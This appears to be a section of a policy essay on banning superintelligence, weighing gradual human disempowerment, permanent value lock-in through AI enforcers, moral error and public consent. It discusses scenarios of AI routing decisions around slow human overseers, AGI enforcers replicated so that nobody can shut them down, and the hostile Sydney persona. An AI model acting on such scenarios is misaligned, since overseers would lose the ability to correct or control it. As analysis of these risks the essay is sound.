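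They also describe an early case of culture that spreads through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in another company's AI. Sydney did little harm, but it became part of the culture largely because machines could reproduce it easily.

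Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people with money will still decide which culture sells. He expects them to copy whoever is visibly flourishing and avoid whatever makes its fans miserable. Kulveit answers that culture shapes the tastes behind people's choices, and that anonymous social media users with almost no money already influence billionaires. Another participant in the discussion recalls that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked it, because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap for everyone, in which case people defending human influence might compete well with only 1% of the other side's budget.

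### The state

Kulveit and colleagues, following Charles Tilly, argue that governments became more responsive because states needed their citizens' work, taxes and military service. Even autocracies had to educate their workers and give them some legal protection, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

Automation could change a government's incentives. In a hypothetical country, the government taxes all income at 30%. Before automation, most income is wages. Afterwards, output has tripled, but most of it goes to the owners of AI firms.

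| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Extra tax if wages rise by 5% | 9 | 2.25 |
| Extra tax if owners' income rises by 1% | 1.2 | 8.55 |

Suppose the government could spend 8 units of money on schools and clinics that would raise wages by 5%. Before automation, the programme would bring in 9 units in tax, so even a selfish government would pay for it. After automation, it would bring in only 2.25. If the government instead spent the 8 units on a power station for data centres, and this raised owners' income by 1%, the government would lose money before automation and make a small profit afterwards. Workers would also have less power to threaten the government with a strike, because a month-long general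 strike would cost the treasury at least 5% of its annual revenue before automation but about 0.4% afterwards.

Yet the government could easily afford to be generous. Workers used to keep 420 after tax and now keep 105. Making up the difference of 315 would leave the government 585 for everything else, almost twice its old budget. Automation has made this state far more able to look after people, but it has also removed one of the state's reasons for doing so.

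The example doesn't depend on falling wages. Suppose wages stayed at 600, which is closer to Restrepo's result, and output rose to 12,000. Schools and clinics would still pay for themselves, but a month's strike would cost the treasury only 0.4% of its revenue. Such a state might keep investing in its people but have little reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Forethought, compare this with states that live on oil revenue, known as *rentier states*. They add that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that such a government can use its wealth to keep the army and the social elite loyal. The comparison is imperfect, because even the richest oil monarchy needs people to police its streets and run its ministries, and so has to keep many of them content. A state with AI police and officials might not, which could make it less accountable than any oil state. However,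 Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries that automate while they have working elections may do as well. AI companies, unlike oilfields, can also move abroad or lobby for lower taxes, so an automated state might have to please a few firms instead of its citizens.

Pensions are another reason to doubt that states treat people well only when they are useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. After automation, people would still have votes, but the state would no longer need the workers who now support this spending.

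### How one loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that could help the economy, culture and the state correct one another can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion can shame both, but tobacco companies also used their profits for decades to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same reason to spend on politics and persuasion, and every law they weakened would bring in more money to spend.

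Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. If the state pays everyone an income because wages have vanished, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they think. Giving voters more direct control would help with both problems, unless AI had already changed what voters wanted.

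Davidson asks why the three systems, which work fairly well at the start, wouldn't help keep one another working well. The best answer is that AI becomes cheaper in all three at once, and in each of them someone profits when AI replaces more people. That makes a gradual loss of human influence likely if nobody acts, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to act while they still had plenty of influence.

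### Is human influence already shifting?

Kulveit and colleagues would measure disempowerment by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. The evidence from 2026 is less direct, such as a February article in Fortune (2026) advising executives that if people have to approve every meaningful choice, "the organization becomes its own bottleneck". This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues predicted, but we can't tell from advice how many firms have followed it.

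*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far weaker than superintelligence, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. If so, weaker AI could start humanity's loss of influence, and a ban on superintelligence might not stop it. Labour's stable share of American GDP suggests that this process hadn't got far by the time Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But that share may be a late signal, since by Restrepo's arithmetic it would hardly move until computers had become thousands of times as powerful.

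### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would absorb its owners' power, whereas a tool adds to it. According to his summary, meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His argument that a superintelligence would resist its controllers and win no longer applies if alignment is solved. But he also argues that people would be too slow to direct even a perfectly aligned system, and would understand too little of what it did.

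Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes an analogy in which humanity is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, and AI is her staff. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They mean well, but they can't keep waiting for her, so they route decisions around her until the company more or less runs itself. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive". The speed is plausible, since Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed (*The Adolescence of Technology*). At 50 times, an AI would do 200 years' work in the four years between US presidential elections.

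Speed alone doesn't take control away, though. The slow executive could decide in advance what the company may spend and which decisions have to wait for her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that people can keep effective control without approving every action if they restrict a system's permissions, monitor it automatically and rehearse their response to trouble. An aligned AI could design ten versions of a new town in an afternoon, then wait a year while the residents debated them.

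The harder problem is that the residents may not understand the AI's plans well enough to judge whether it has described them fairly, and they can choose only among the plans it offers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people can contest power only if they can tell when somebody is using it arbitrarily. That takes a level of understanding similar to that of whoever holds the power. An aligned AI would presumably describe the plans honestly, but the residents would then be relying on its honesty more than on their own ability to check it.

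People could also lose the practical ability to shut AI down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that an organisation may keep the authority to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. If a superintelligence ran every hospital and power grid, people would be afraid to switch it off.

Davidson questions whether this kind of dependence is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get by deciding everything themselves. Aguirre's argument therefore proves less than its title suggests. People could stop making most decisions and still live under decisions they would endorse, but they would have little chance of correcting the problem if those decisions stopped serving them.

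### Would loyal advisers prevent it?

Davidson's main reason for doubting gradual disempowerment is that, if alignment is solved, people could ask brilliant, truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose their influence and what to do about it. He argues that people would own the machines and receive the income from them, which their AI advisers could invest. Even if AIs earned wages, competition between copies would drive their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it at more than 50%. Perhaps a few dozen people are in charge of the leading states and AI companies, and Davidson sees no reason why they would let themselves lose power after their advisers had warned them. Because the process would be gradual, everybody would also have time to respond.

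Davidson guesses that all humans losing their power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result. Both estimates rest mostly on judgement, and Davidson calls his notes "very rough".

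Davidson's objection implies only that some people would keep their influence. He agrees that the state could lose interest in citizens whose work it doesn't need, and that wealth and power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. Torges's 23% doesn't include this outcome, because nobody would have seized power. Anyone weighing a ban should count it too, because most people would still have lost their influence.

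Kulveit argues that even the people at the top could lose their influence, because he expects a ministry's AI to be loyal to the ministry rather than to the minister. The minister might end up approving whatever the AI proposed, much as Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is used. A critic in the same discussion objected that kings didn't lose power that quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs gave way peacefully. The critic's argument is stronger, because rulers have generally noticed when they were losing power, and those with loyal AI would notice sooner.

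Kulveit grants that a more ambitious kind of alignment would remove the danger. AI systems that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection wouldn't let institutions drift away from people's interests. So gradual disempowerment is much more of a threat with intent-aligned AI than with value-aligned AI, where people would already have handed their final decisions to the AI.

Good advice also helps only people who want to hear it. Leaders regularly choose bad advisers today, and an AI that does what its user wants will flatter a user who wants flattery. Davidson used this to build the strongest case he could against his own view. In his story, companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes their other products look bad, governments prefer AI that justifies their policies, and the few people who keep honest advisers own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every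 vote. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* is less hopeful, and asks whether a public that is already badly informed could recognise the problem and coordinate a response.

### Competition and coordination

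People might see the loss coming and still feel unable to stop it. Chapter 7 of *Keep the Future Human*, also by Aguirre, describes a chief executive and a military commander whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. Both have to do the same or lose. The AI's advice keeps proving good, until all they do is click "yes, go ahead".

A country can fall behind its rivals economically and still do well. Suppose, for illustration, that one country keeps people in charge and its economy grows by 10% a year, while a rival hands everything to AI and grows by 20%. If they start out equal, the rival's economy will be twice as large after eight years. But the cautious country's economy will also have more than doubled, and its people may be happy with that. They are in trouble only if the rival can use its size against them, by outbidding them for scarce resources or building a stronger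 army. The argument from competition is therefore much stronger for armed forces than for ordinary businesses such as bakeries.

Davidson adds that competition may force people to give up decisions but doesn't force them to give up ownership. An investor can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that some people would make worse bargains, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for giving their AI full control of what they owned afterwards. Each bargain would put pressure on others to match it. Even a loyal adviser couldn't stop a client who understood the terms and accepted them.

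The remaining hope is that competitors agree to hold back. Davidson treats this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if everyone cheats. Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 a year if both keep people in charge and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 that year. A state that cheats gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, because the other state then races too. Cooperating is worthwhile if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But if a single year's lead could bring permanent dominance, the cheater would have no later retaliation to fear.

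AI could help states negotiate, but they would still have to verify the deal. To check that a rival's AI will keep a promise, an inspector needs to see its code and training data, and the rival may fear that the inspector, probably an AI itself, will pass on its secrets. The parties also have to divide the gains from cooperating, with no obviously correct way to do it. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* predicts that AI will make today's coordination failures worse. But very few people would have to agree. Tom Reed's summary of an interview on the subject suggests that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

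An agreement among ten leaders would protect only their own influence, so everyone else would need additional protection. Davidson suggests that the state give every citizen money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. In the invented country above, a 25% stake in all capital would pay citizens about 712 a year before tax, more than the 600 they used to earn in wages.

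The state would still have to enforce citizens' ownership. Davidson points out that property already depends on the state. But a worker who loses her savings can go back to work, while a shareholder whose labour nobody wants has nothing to fall back on. Citizens would have the best chance of winning secure ownership while employers and governments still needed them, because strikes would give them leverage.

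## Could mistakes made with an aligned superintelligence become permanent?

Citizens who kept their property, votes and influence could still use them badly. Societies have eventually undone many of their worst mistakes, often because the people responsible died, their children disagreed with them, or a rival did better. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558 after five years on the throne. Elizabeth I then outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Each queen thought she was protecting the true religion, and an aligned superintelligence could have let either of them make her religious policy permanent.

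### How lock-in could work

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), names three things that have stopped people from controlling the distant future. They die, they can't precisely choose the values of the next generation, and they can't build institutions that will reliably pursue their goals afterwards. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could remove the last of these limits. As MacAskill retells their argument, a world government that wanted to enforce a constitution indefinitely would:

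1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Make every police and military AI obey the constitution, consult this AGI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from building AI soldiers that wouldn't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems now in charge still have the goals they started with.

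No human institution can do the last of these. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means.

Invented figures show how much difference exact copying makes. If an institution staffed by people has a 1% chance each year of abandoning its founding values, it has a 37% chance of keeping them for a century and almost no chance of keeping them for a thousand years. Ten sites could instead each hold a copy of the AGI and replace any copy that another site loses. If each site has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year is one in 10²⁰. The values would no longer erode on their own, though the real risk of losing them would be higher than this because a war could hit every site at once.

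The enforcer also needs to be safe from outside rivals, and a world government would have none. Separate countries could each entrench their own system if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Two countries could also bind each other with a treaty that AI enforced on both sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such a treaty might stay in force even if both countries came to regret it.

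AI could remove the other two limits. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose what they value. MacAskill therefore expects a future dictatorship's subjects to be designed to support it sincerely. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a believer could then make his faith immune to evidence.

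A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If it was fairly sure of ten years in power, it could use them to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls over time. With a constant 10% risk in each term, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and would eventually fall. If the risk began at 10% and halved with every term, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

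Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he admits that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. People could still live under a mistake for thousands of years before then. MacAskill expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, and he attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

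The best technical objection to the design is that nobody knows how to give an AGI a goal and be sure it will keep that goal. Solving alignment would remove this objection and give a government the main thing it would need to make its values permanent.

### When nobody can undo a mistake, and when nobody will

A change is physically irreversible if nobody could undo it, as with a death or the loss of a species. It is politically irreversible if people could undo it but those with the power to do so never will. MacAskill rejects definitions of lock-in that require escape to be impossible, because a ruler who could change course but never does also locks in the future.

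The US Constitution originally made one policy irreversible until 1808. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before then, and no amendment could lift that restriction early. Slavery itself had no such explicit protection, but an amendment abolishing it needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, and there were enough slave states to block one. It took a civil war to remove that obstacle. An unbeatable AI enforcing the constitution would have accepted a valid amendment, but it would also have stopped the war that made one possible.

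The government that builds a superintelligent enforcer can still switch it off at first. But once the enforcer commands every army and police force, even a later generation that unanimously wanted a change might be physically unable to make one, unless the designers had allowed for it.

Space settlement could have a similar effect. According to MacAskill, the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If settled star systems were easy to defend, whoever claimed them first, or was rich enough to win them at auction, could keep them indefinitely. Nobody could catch the spacecraft, but MacAskill imagines them building radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. Their senders could then still correct a mistake if they had designed the settlers to accept corrections.

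### Moral error needs no villain

Many people would make their values permanent for good reasons. MacAskill observes that it can seem reckless for a democrat to leave the future open, because fascists might one day take over. Suppose a global convention writes the most generous bill of rights in history, guaranteeing every human being freedom, safety and plenty, and has an AGI enforce it forever. The delegates limit it to human beings because they aren't sure that software can suffer. If software can suffer, it would be permanently denied those protections.

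If some software can suffer, the convention has made it permanently legal to treat trillions of minds as equipment. Nobody there was cruel, the AI did exactly what the participants meant it to do, and every human may be delighted with the result. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), argue that a single flaw like this could ruin much of the future's value even in a world that everyone approves of.

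*Digital minds* are AI systems, or computer copies of people, that might have experiences. Nobody can reliably test whether a given system has them. The delegates could also have made the opposite mistake, by giving full rights to machines that feel nothing. Those machines would have a claim to resources that people or animals could have enjoyed. If they could vote, a company could win an election by copying its software.

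People may be making a comparable mistake about animals now. They kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food each year, mostly chickens, and raise many of them in crowded sheds. If this is a grave wrong, hundreds of millions of kind people pay for it every day, as many respectable people once bought slave-grown sugar. A civilisation that settled other planets with today's farming methods would multiply the number of animals treated this way.

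Caution doesn't always help, because it may not be clear which choice is the cautious one. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list a dozen subjects on which a future society could go wrong, including digital beings, inequality, the division of space, and how much happiness can make up for suffering. For most of these subjects, they find no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

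The ethics of population size is one of the hardest. On the *total view*, a world is better the more welfare it contains altogether. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and a life below the threshold makes the world worse. These invented figures use a threshold of 20:

| | Smaller, richer world | Larger, poorer world |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
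| Welfare of each person | 100 | 10 |
| Value on the total view | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Value on the critical-level view | 0.8 trillion | −10 trillion |

The larger world is ten times better on the total view and a disaster on the other. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, but a society that could fill a galaxy would have to act on some answer.

### Terrible futures and mediocre ones

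A future can go wrong by containing terrible things or by lacking good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of the future is found by multiplying many factors, each between zero and one. A society that scored 0.9 on each of ten factors would get only about 0.35 of the possible value, according to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*. If it scored 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth, it would get 0.1.

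The model multiplies only positive numbers, so it cannot represent a future worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* calls this a major mistake and points out that people could easily create such a future. They might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, deny moral consideration to digital beings, or punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

The case for a ban based on moral error is much easier to accept when the mistakes have victims. Almost everybody would accept that permanent, widespread suffering is a catastrophe. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's standards, a contented civilisation that stayed on Earth for a billion years instead of settling other stars may also have wasted nearly all the good it could have done. But someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, or about people who actually exist, could reasonably call that civilisation a success.

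A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet planes are common because engineers set out to build them. Future people might likewise reach a great outcome if enough of them were aiming for one.

### Can people leave the moral questions until afterwards?

One response is to build the superintelligence first and use it to help answer the moral questions. People could agree to a *long reflection*, a period in which they put off irreversible choices until they had worked out what they valued. They might keep working to improve medicine and end poverty, for example, but wait before settling the galaxy or creating trillions of digital minds.

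Michael Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that people can't count on having a chance to reflect. Fixing the AI's values would leave no time for it, and if the AI could still be changed, somebody could seize or misuse it before people finished reflecting. They would need an impartial government to protect that process from a takeover, but Dickens thinks superintelligence will, by strong default, end liberal democracy.

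Fixed values could also start out right and become wrong later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons. People have often changed their view of what is good after learning something new, and they may do so again, especially if the AI transforms how they live. An AI that improves itself, or a successor it builds, may also interpret the same goals differently.

Designers could try to avoid permanent mistakes by fixing a procedure instead of a list of values. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then acts on that. Dickens suggests that something like this may be the best option for an AI with fixed values, but says no developer is working out how to do it. The designers would still have to decide whose wishes count, and what to do if people still disagreed after thinking for longer.

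Dickens's argument applies more fully to politics than to moral philosophy. If people could change the AI's values, and had already made it safe from capture and misuse, they could leave the ethics of population size for another century. But they need secure control of the AI before they build it. Some moral questions can't be postponed either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. An AI that runs a billion copies of itself to study whether digital minds can suffer has to treat those copies in some way before it knows the answer.

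### Two replies to Dickens

One commenter proposed avoiding the choice between fixed and changeable values by building an AI that changes its values only through a legitimate process. Dickens feared that nobody could repair a mistake in the part that stayed fixed. Dickens cited the researcher Max Harms, who argues that complete corrigibility is a safer target than any set of values because designers who narrowly miss it can still repair the result.

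How bad a near miss would be depends on what the process gets wrong. If only human representatives can approve changes, digital minds can't vote on whether they should get a vote. But voters do sometimes extend the vote to people who lack it. About two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a 1959 referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections, but about two-thirds supported it in another referendum in 1971. The process corrected its mistake even though it excluded the people it wronged, but generations of women died before it did. This is a reason to prefer an imperfect process to fixed values, as long as the process can change who takes part in it.

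Another commenter argued that if alignment is solved, all the problems Dickens lists become a single political struggle over whose values the AI adopts. The commenter reasoned that a superintelligence that has to keep checking with its owner will lose to one that doesn't, so owners will end up with systems that act independently on what the owners would want after careful thought. If several such systems are equally strong, they will agree to pursue a mixture of their owners' values. An owner who cares about animals will have an AI that does too, and the same goes for digital minds, unemployment and the other problems. On this view, the remaining task is to make sure the right people are involved when somebody first switches the AI on.

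Dickens found most of these steps reasonable but replied that there is "basically zero chance that good people will win a power struggle over ASI". The commenter hadn't meant that the struggle would be easy. He compared it to getting the right person elected president, but with far higher stakes. He also had some sympathy for a pause.

The commenter is right that much of the difficulty is political. But animals can't bargain, and neither can digital minds that don't exist yet, so both depend on a negotiator who cares about them. How much that negotiator could achieve depends on the rules. Forethought considers trade between people with different moral views the most likely route to a mostly great future. Suppose 99 of 100 negotiators care only about life on Earth, and one cares about how people use distant galaxies. She can give up her say over Earth in return for the galaxies, and all 100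 get nearly everything they want. Trade would do less for farm animals, because the 99 want cheap meat and she would have to offer them something they liked better. If one person had already won the struggle outright, he would not need to trade with her.

### Would a superintelligence be good at moral philosophy?

The same commenter expected an aligned AI to avoid moral errors because drawing correct inferences is "a superintelligence's whole schtick". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for years, replied that an AI could be superhuman at everything else and still lack philosophical skill. He also thinks that even people who don't believe in objective moral truths still have to worry about moral errors, since they could, for instance, be wrong about what they would want after more thought.

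Dai gave his reasons in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), written when image generators could paint landscapes well but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Their training data had few clear pictures of hands. Developers were later able to improve the generators because hands are easy to photograph and anyone can spot a badly drawn one. Good philosophy is also rare in the training data, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, and experts disagree about which answers are good. AI may therefore improve much faster in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in philosophy.

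Dai argued that people might not notice if an AI were bad at philosophy, because developers will make AI persuasive and people have little defence against a bad argument that sounds good. He was replying to a reader who thought people would notice and wouldn't put such an AI in charge. He said people might also lock in their current religion or ideology to show their loyalty, without asking an AI whether it was true. He considered philosophical mistakes more dangerous than bad economic policy, because a country can probably recover from bad economic policy.

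The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. Even if they can't, he expects AI to get closer to those answers than people do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and gave them some philosophical ability by accident, so developers who aim for that ability should be able to do better. He ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students at philosophy.

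He also describes a plan from Carl Shulman for judging answers that nobody can check. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others preferring simpler theories. They would test which did best on questions with known answers, such as forecasts and scientific problems, and then ask those systems about ethics. The plan fails if ethics requires a different kind of reasoning, or if an AI needs to start with the right moral intuitions, since one that starts with the wrong ones might only make its mistaken views more consistent.

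A 60% chance is a good reason to consult such an AI, but not to make its first answers permanent. Even if the AI finds the right answer, people may not act on it. An intent-aligned AI could give a minister a flawless argument against factory farming and still help him build more factory farms if he asked.

### Institutions that can't correct themselves either

Societies can keep making the same mistake for a very long time even without superintelligence, as they did with slavery, which lasted for thousands of years. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human weaknesses that let bad ideas persist, such as falling easily for flattery, hero worship and philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible. It warns that making AI obey people with these weaknesses is only a partial solution.

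Wise AI might help people overcome their mistakes. The philosophers Clay and Ontiveros think AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. An AI adviser could find the contradiction in a politician's argument, or show a voter what life is like for a battery hen. If such help ended factory farming 50 years sooner, it would spare about four trillion land animals at today's numbers. But mistakes have always had a chance of ending when their defenders died or lost power, and a superintelligence might remove that chance by enforcing them. AI advisers make lasting mistakes less likely only if people can still act on the advice.

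MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in an interview that people shouldn't aim for any particular utopia, because their best guesses today may contain errors they can't yet see. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. The US Constitution protected the slave trade only until 1808, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January that year, the first day it could. A treaty on space or digital minds could similarly lapse after 20 years unless every party renewed it. But the expiry date would achieve little if those who benefited from the treaty could use the 20 years to make themselves impossible to remove.

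## Does building superintelligence need the public's consent?

Anna Mohr agreed to surgery on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that operating without her permission was battery, even if he had done it skilfully.

Some people object to superintelligence for a similar reason. They think a few companies would wrong people by remaking everyone's lives without their consent, even if nobody seized power or misused the technology and most lives got better.

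### What advocates of a ban say about consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes "strong public buy-in" a condition separate from safety, and its preamble lists losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" alongside extinction. Anthony Aguirre, one of the signatories quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), complains that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Another signatory, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants the public to have "a much stronger say".

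Other signatories had different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the statement "a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only its first condition. Solving alignment might satisfy Russell, but Aguirre's complaint would still apply.

Senator Sanders's remarks of 3 September 2026 also combine arguments about safety and consent. He objected to leaving the future to a handful of oligarchs and said, according to his office, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". Most of his other reasons concern loss of control, so this is one of the few that would still apply if alignment were solved.

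Advocates of a ban often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that nobody may expose people to grave risk without their consent. The second is that a life in which nobody needs human work or judgement lacks dignity or purpose. The third is that democratic bodies should decide whether to make irreversible changes.

### Exposing people to risk without permission

Doctors may not enrol people in a dangerous trial without their consent, even to find a cure that would save thousands. If the chance of permanent rule by a few people is anywhere near Torges's 23%, a company that builds superintelligence is in effect enrolling eight billion people in such a trial without their consent.

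Societies impose smaller risks without asking everyone, though. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one in 8,500 Americans, and some of them are pedestrians who never agreed to share the streets with cars. Few people think each pedestrian should have a veto over driving. So the claim that building superintelligence needs the public's consent depends on how large the risk is. If people solved alignment, built good defences against misuse and divided control of the technology well, the remaining risk might become small enough to treat like the risks of traffic. The lack of consent makes the dangers described earlier more serious, because imposing them wrongs people as well as harming them, but the claim would no longer apply if people dealt with those dangers.

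Individual consent is also an impossible standard for a decision that affects everybody, because among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. And if one person may veto building superintelligence because of its risks, someone with an incurable disease could claim a veto over the risks of not building it. They can't both get their way, so people have to make the decision together.

### A life in which nobody needs you

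Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Explaining his choice of name in 2025, he cited Leo XIII, who had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and said that AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". Catholic teaching has long held that work does more than earn a living. John Paul II wrote in 1981 that through work a person becomes, in a sense, "more a human being". Someone who believes this could object to an economy in which everyone had a generous income but nobody's work was needed.

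Nick Bostrom is more hopeful. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what the point of human life would then be. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book explains that Bostrom distinguishes two problems. "Shallow redundancy" means that machines have taken all the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" means that effort has become pointless even in private life. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into their brain.

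In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares the practical demands of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He asks whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without those demands, and answers that they could still have intense pleasure, deep appreciation of beauty, and "artificial purpose", meaning goals they set themselves along with rules about how to reach them. Golf already works this way, since carrying the ball to the hole would defeat the purpose of the game.

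People can fill their time with golf, but nobody needs them to play it. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that under a leading theory of meaning by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, life in such a world would lack something important, because people could no longer add anything of value to it. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory systematically against its rivals nor shows how to weigh wonderful experiences against a loss of meaning. In the interview, Bostrom says people might have to give up or rethink some of their values.

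Even Bostrom, an optimist, expects a real loss, though he thinks the gains could outweigh it. He says that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough on its own. People who disagree about this can't all live as they prefer. A baker could go on baking, but her neighbours would no longer need her bread once a machine made better bread for free. A ban would deny Bostrom's utopia to everyone who would love to live in it. Either way, one group would be imposing its view of a good life on the other, whichever view is right. This is a reason to let the public decide, but it doesn't show which choice is better.

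Protecting the dignity of work may also be a reason to stop AI development earlier than a ban on superintelligence would. AGI could do nearly all paid work without being smarter than everyone, so anyone with this goal has to object to AGI too.

### Who should decide on a change that nobody can undo?

A commenter on thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, had ever met the petition's two conditions. The commenter suspected that the conditions were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

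People have sometimes refused a technology, though nobody voted on the printing press. In 1978 the Austrian government held a referendum on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Of those who voted, 50.5% were against, and the plant never opened.

People have usually been able to give or withhold their consent to a new product after it is built. They can decline to buy it, sue its makers, or elect a government that restricts it. Leaded petrol was on sale for decades and harmed many children before governments banned it, but the ban worked because the oil companies couldn't prevent it forever. The usual practice of building first and regulating later assumes that the public will still be able to refuse. If a few people used superintelligence to make themselves impossible to remove, or to fix a set of values permanently, the public would lose that ability.

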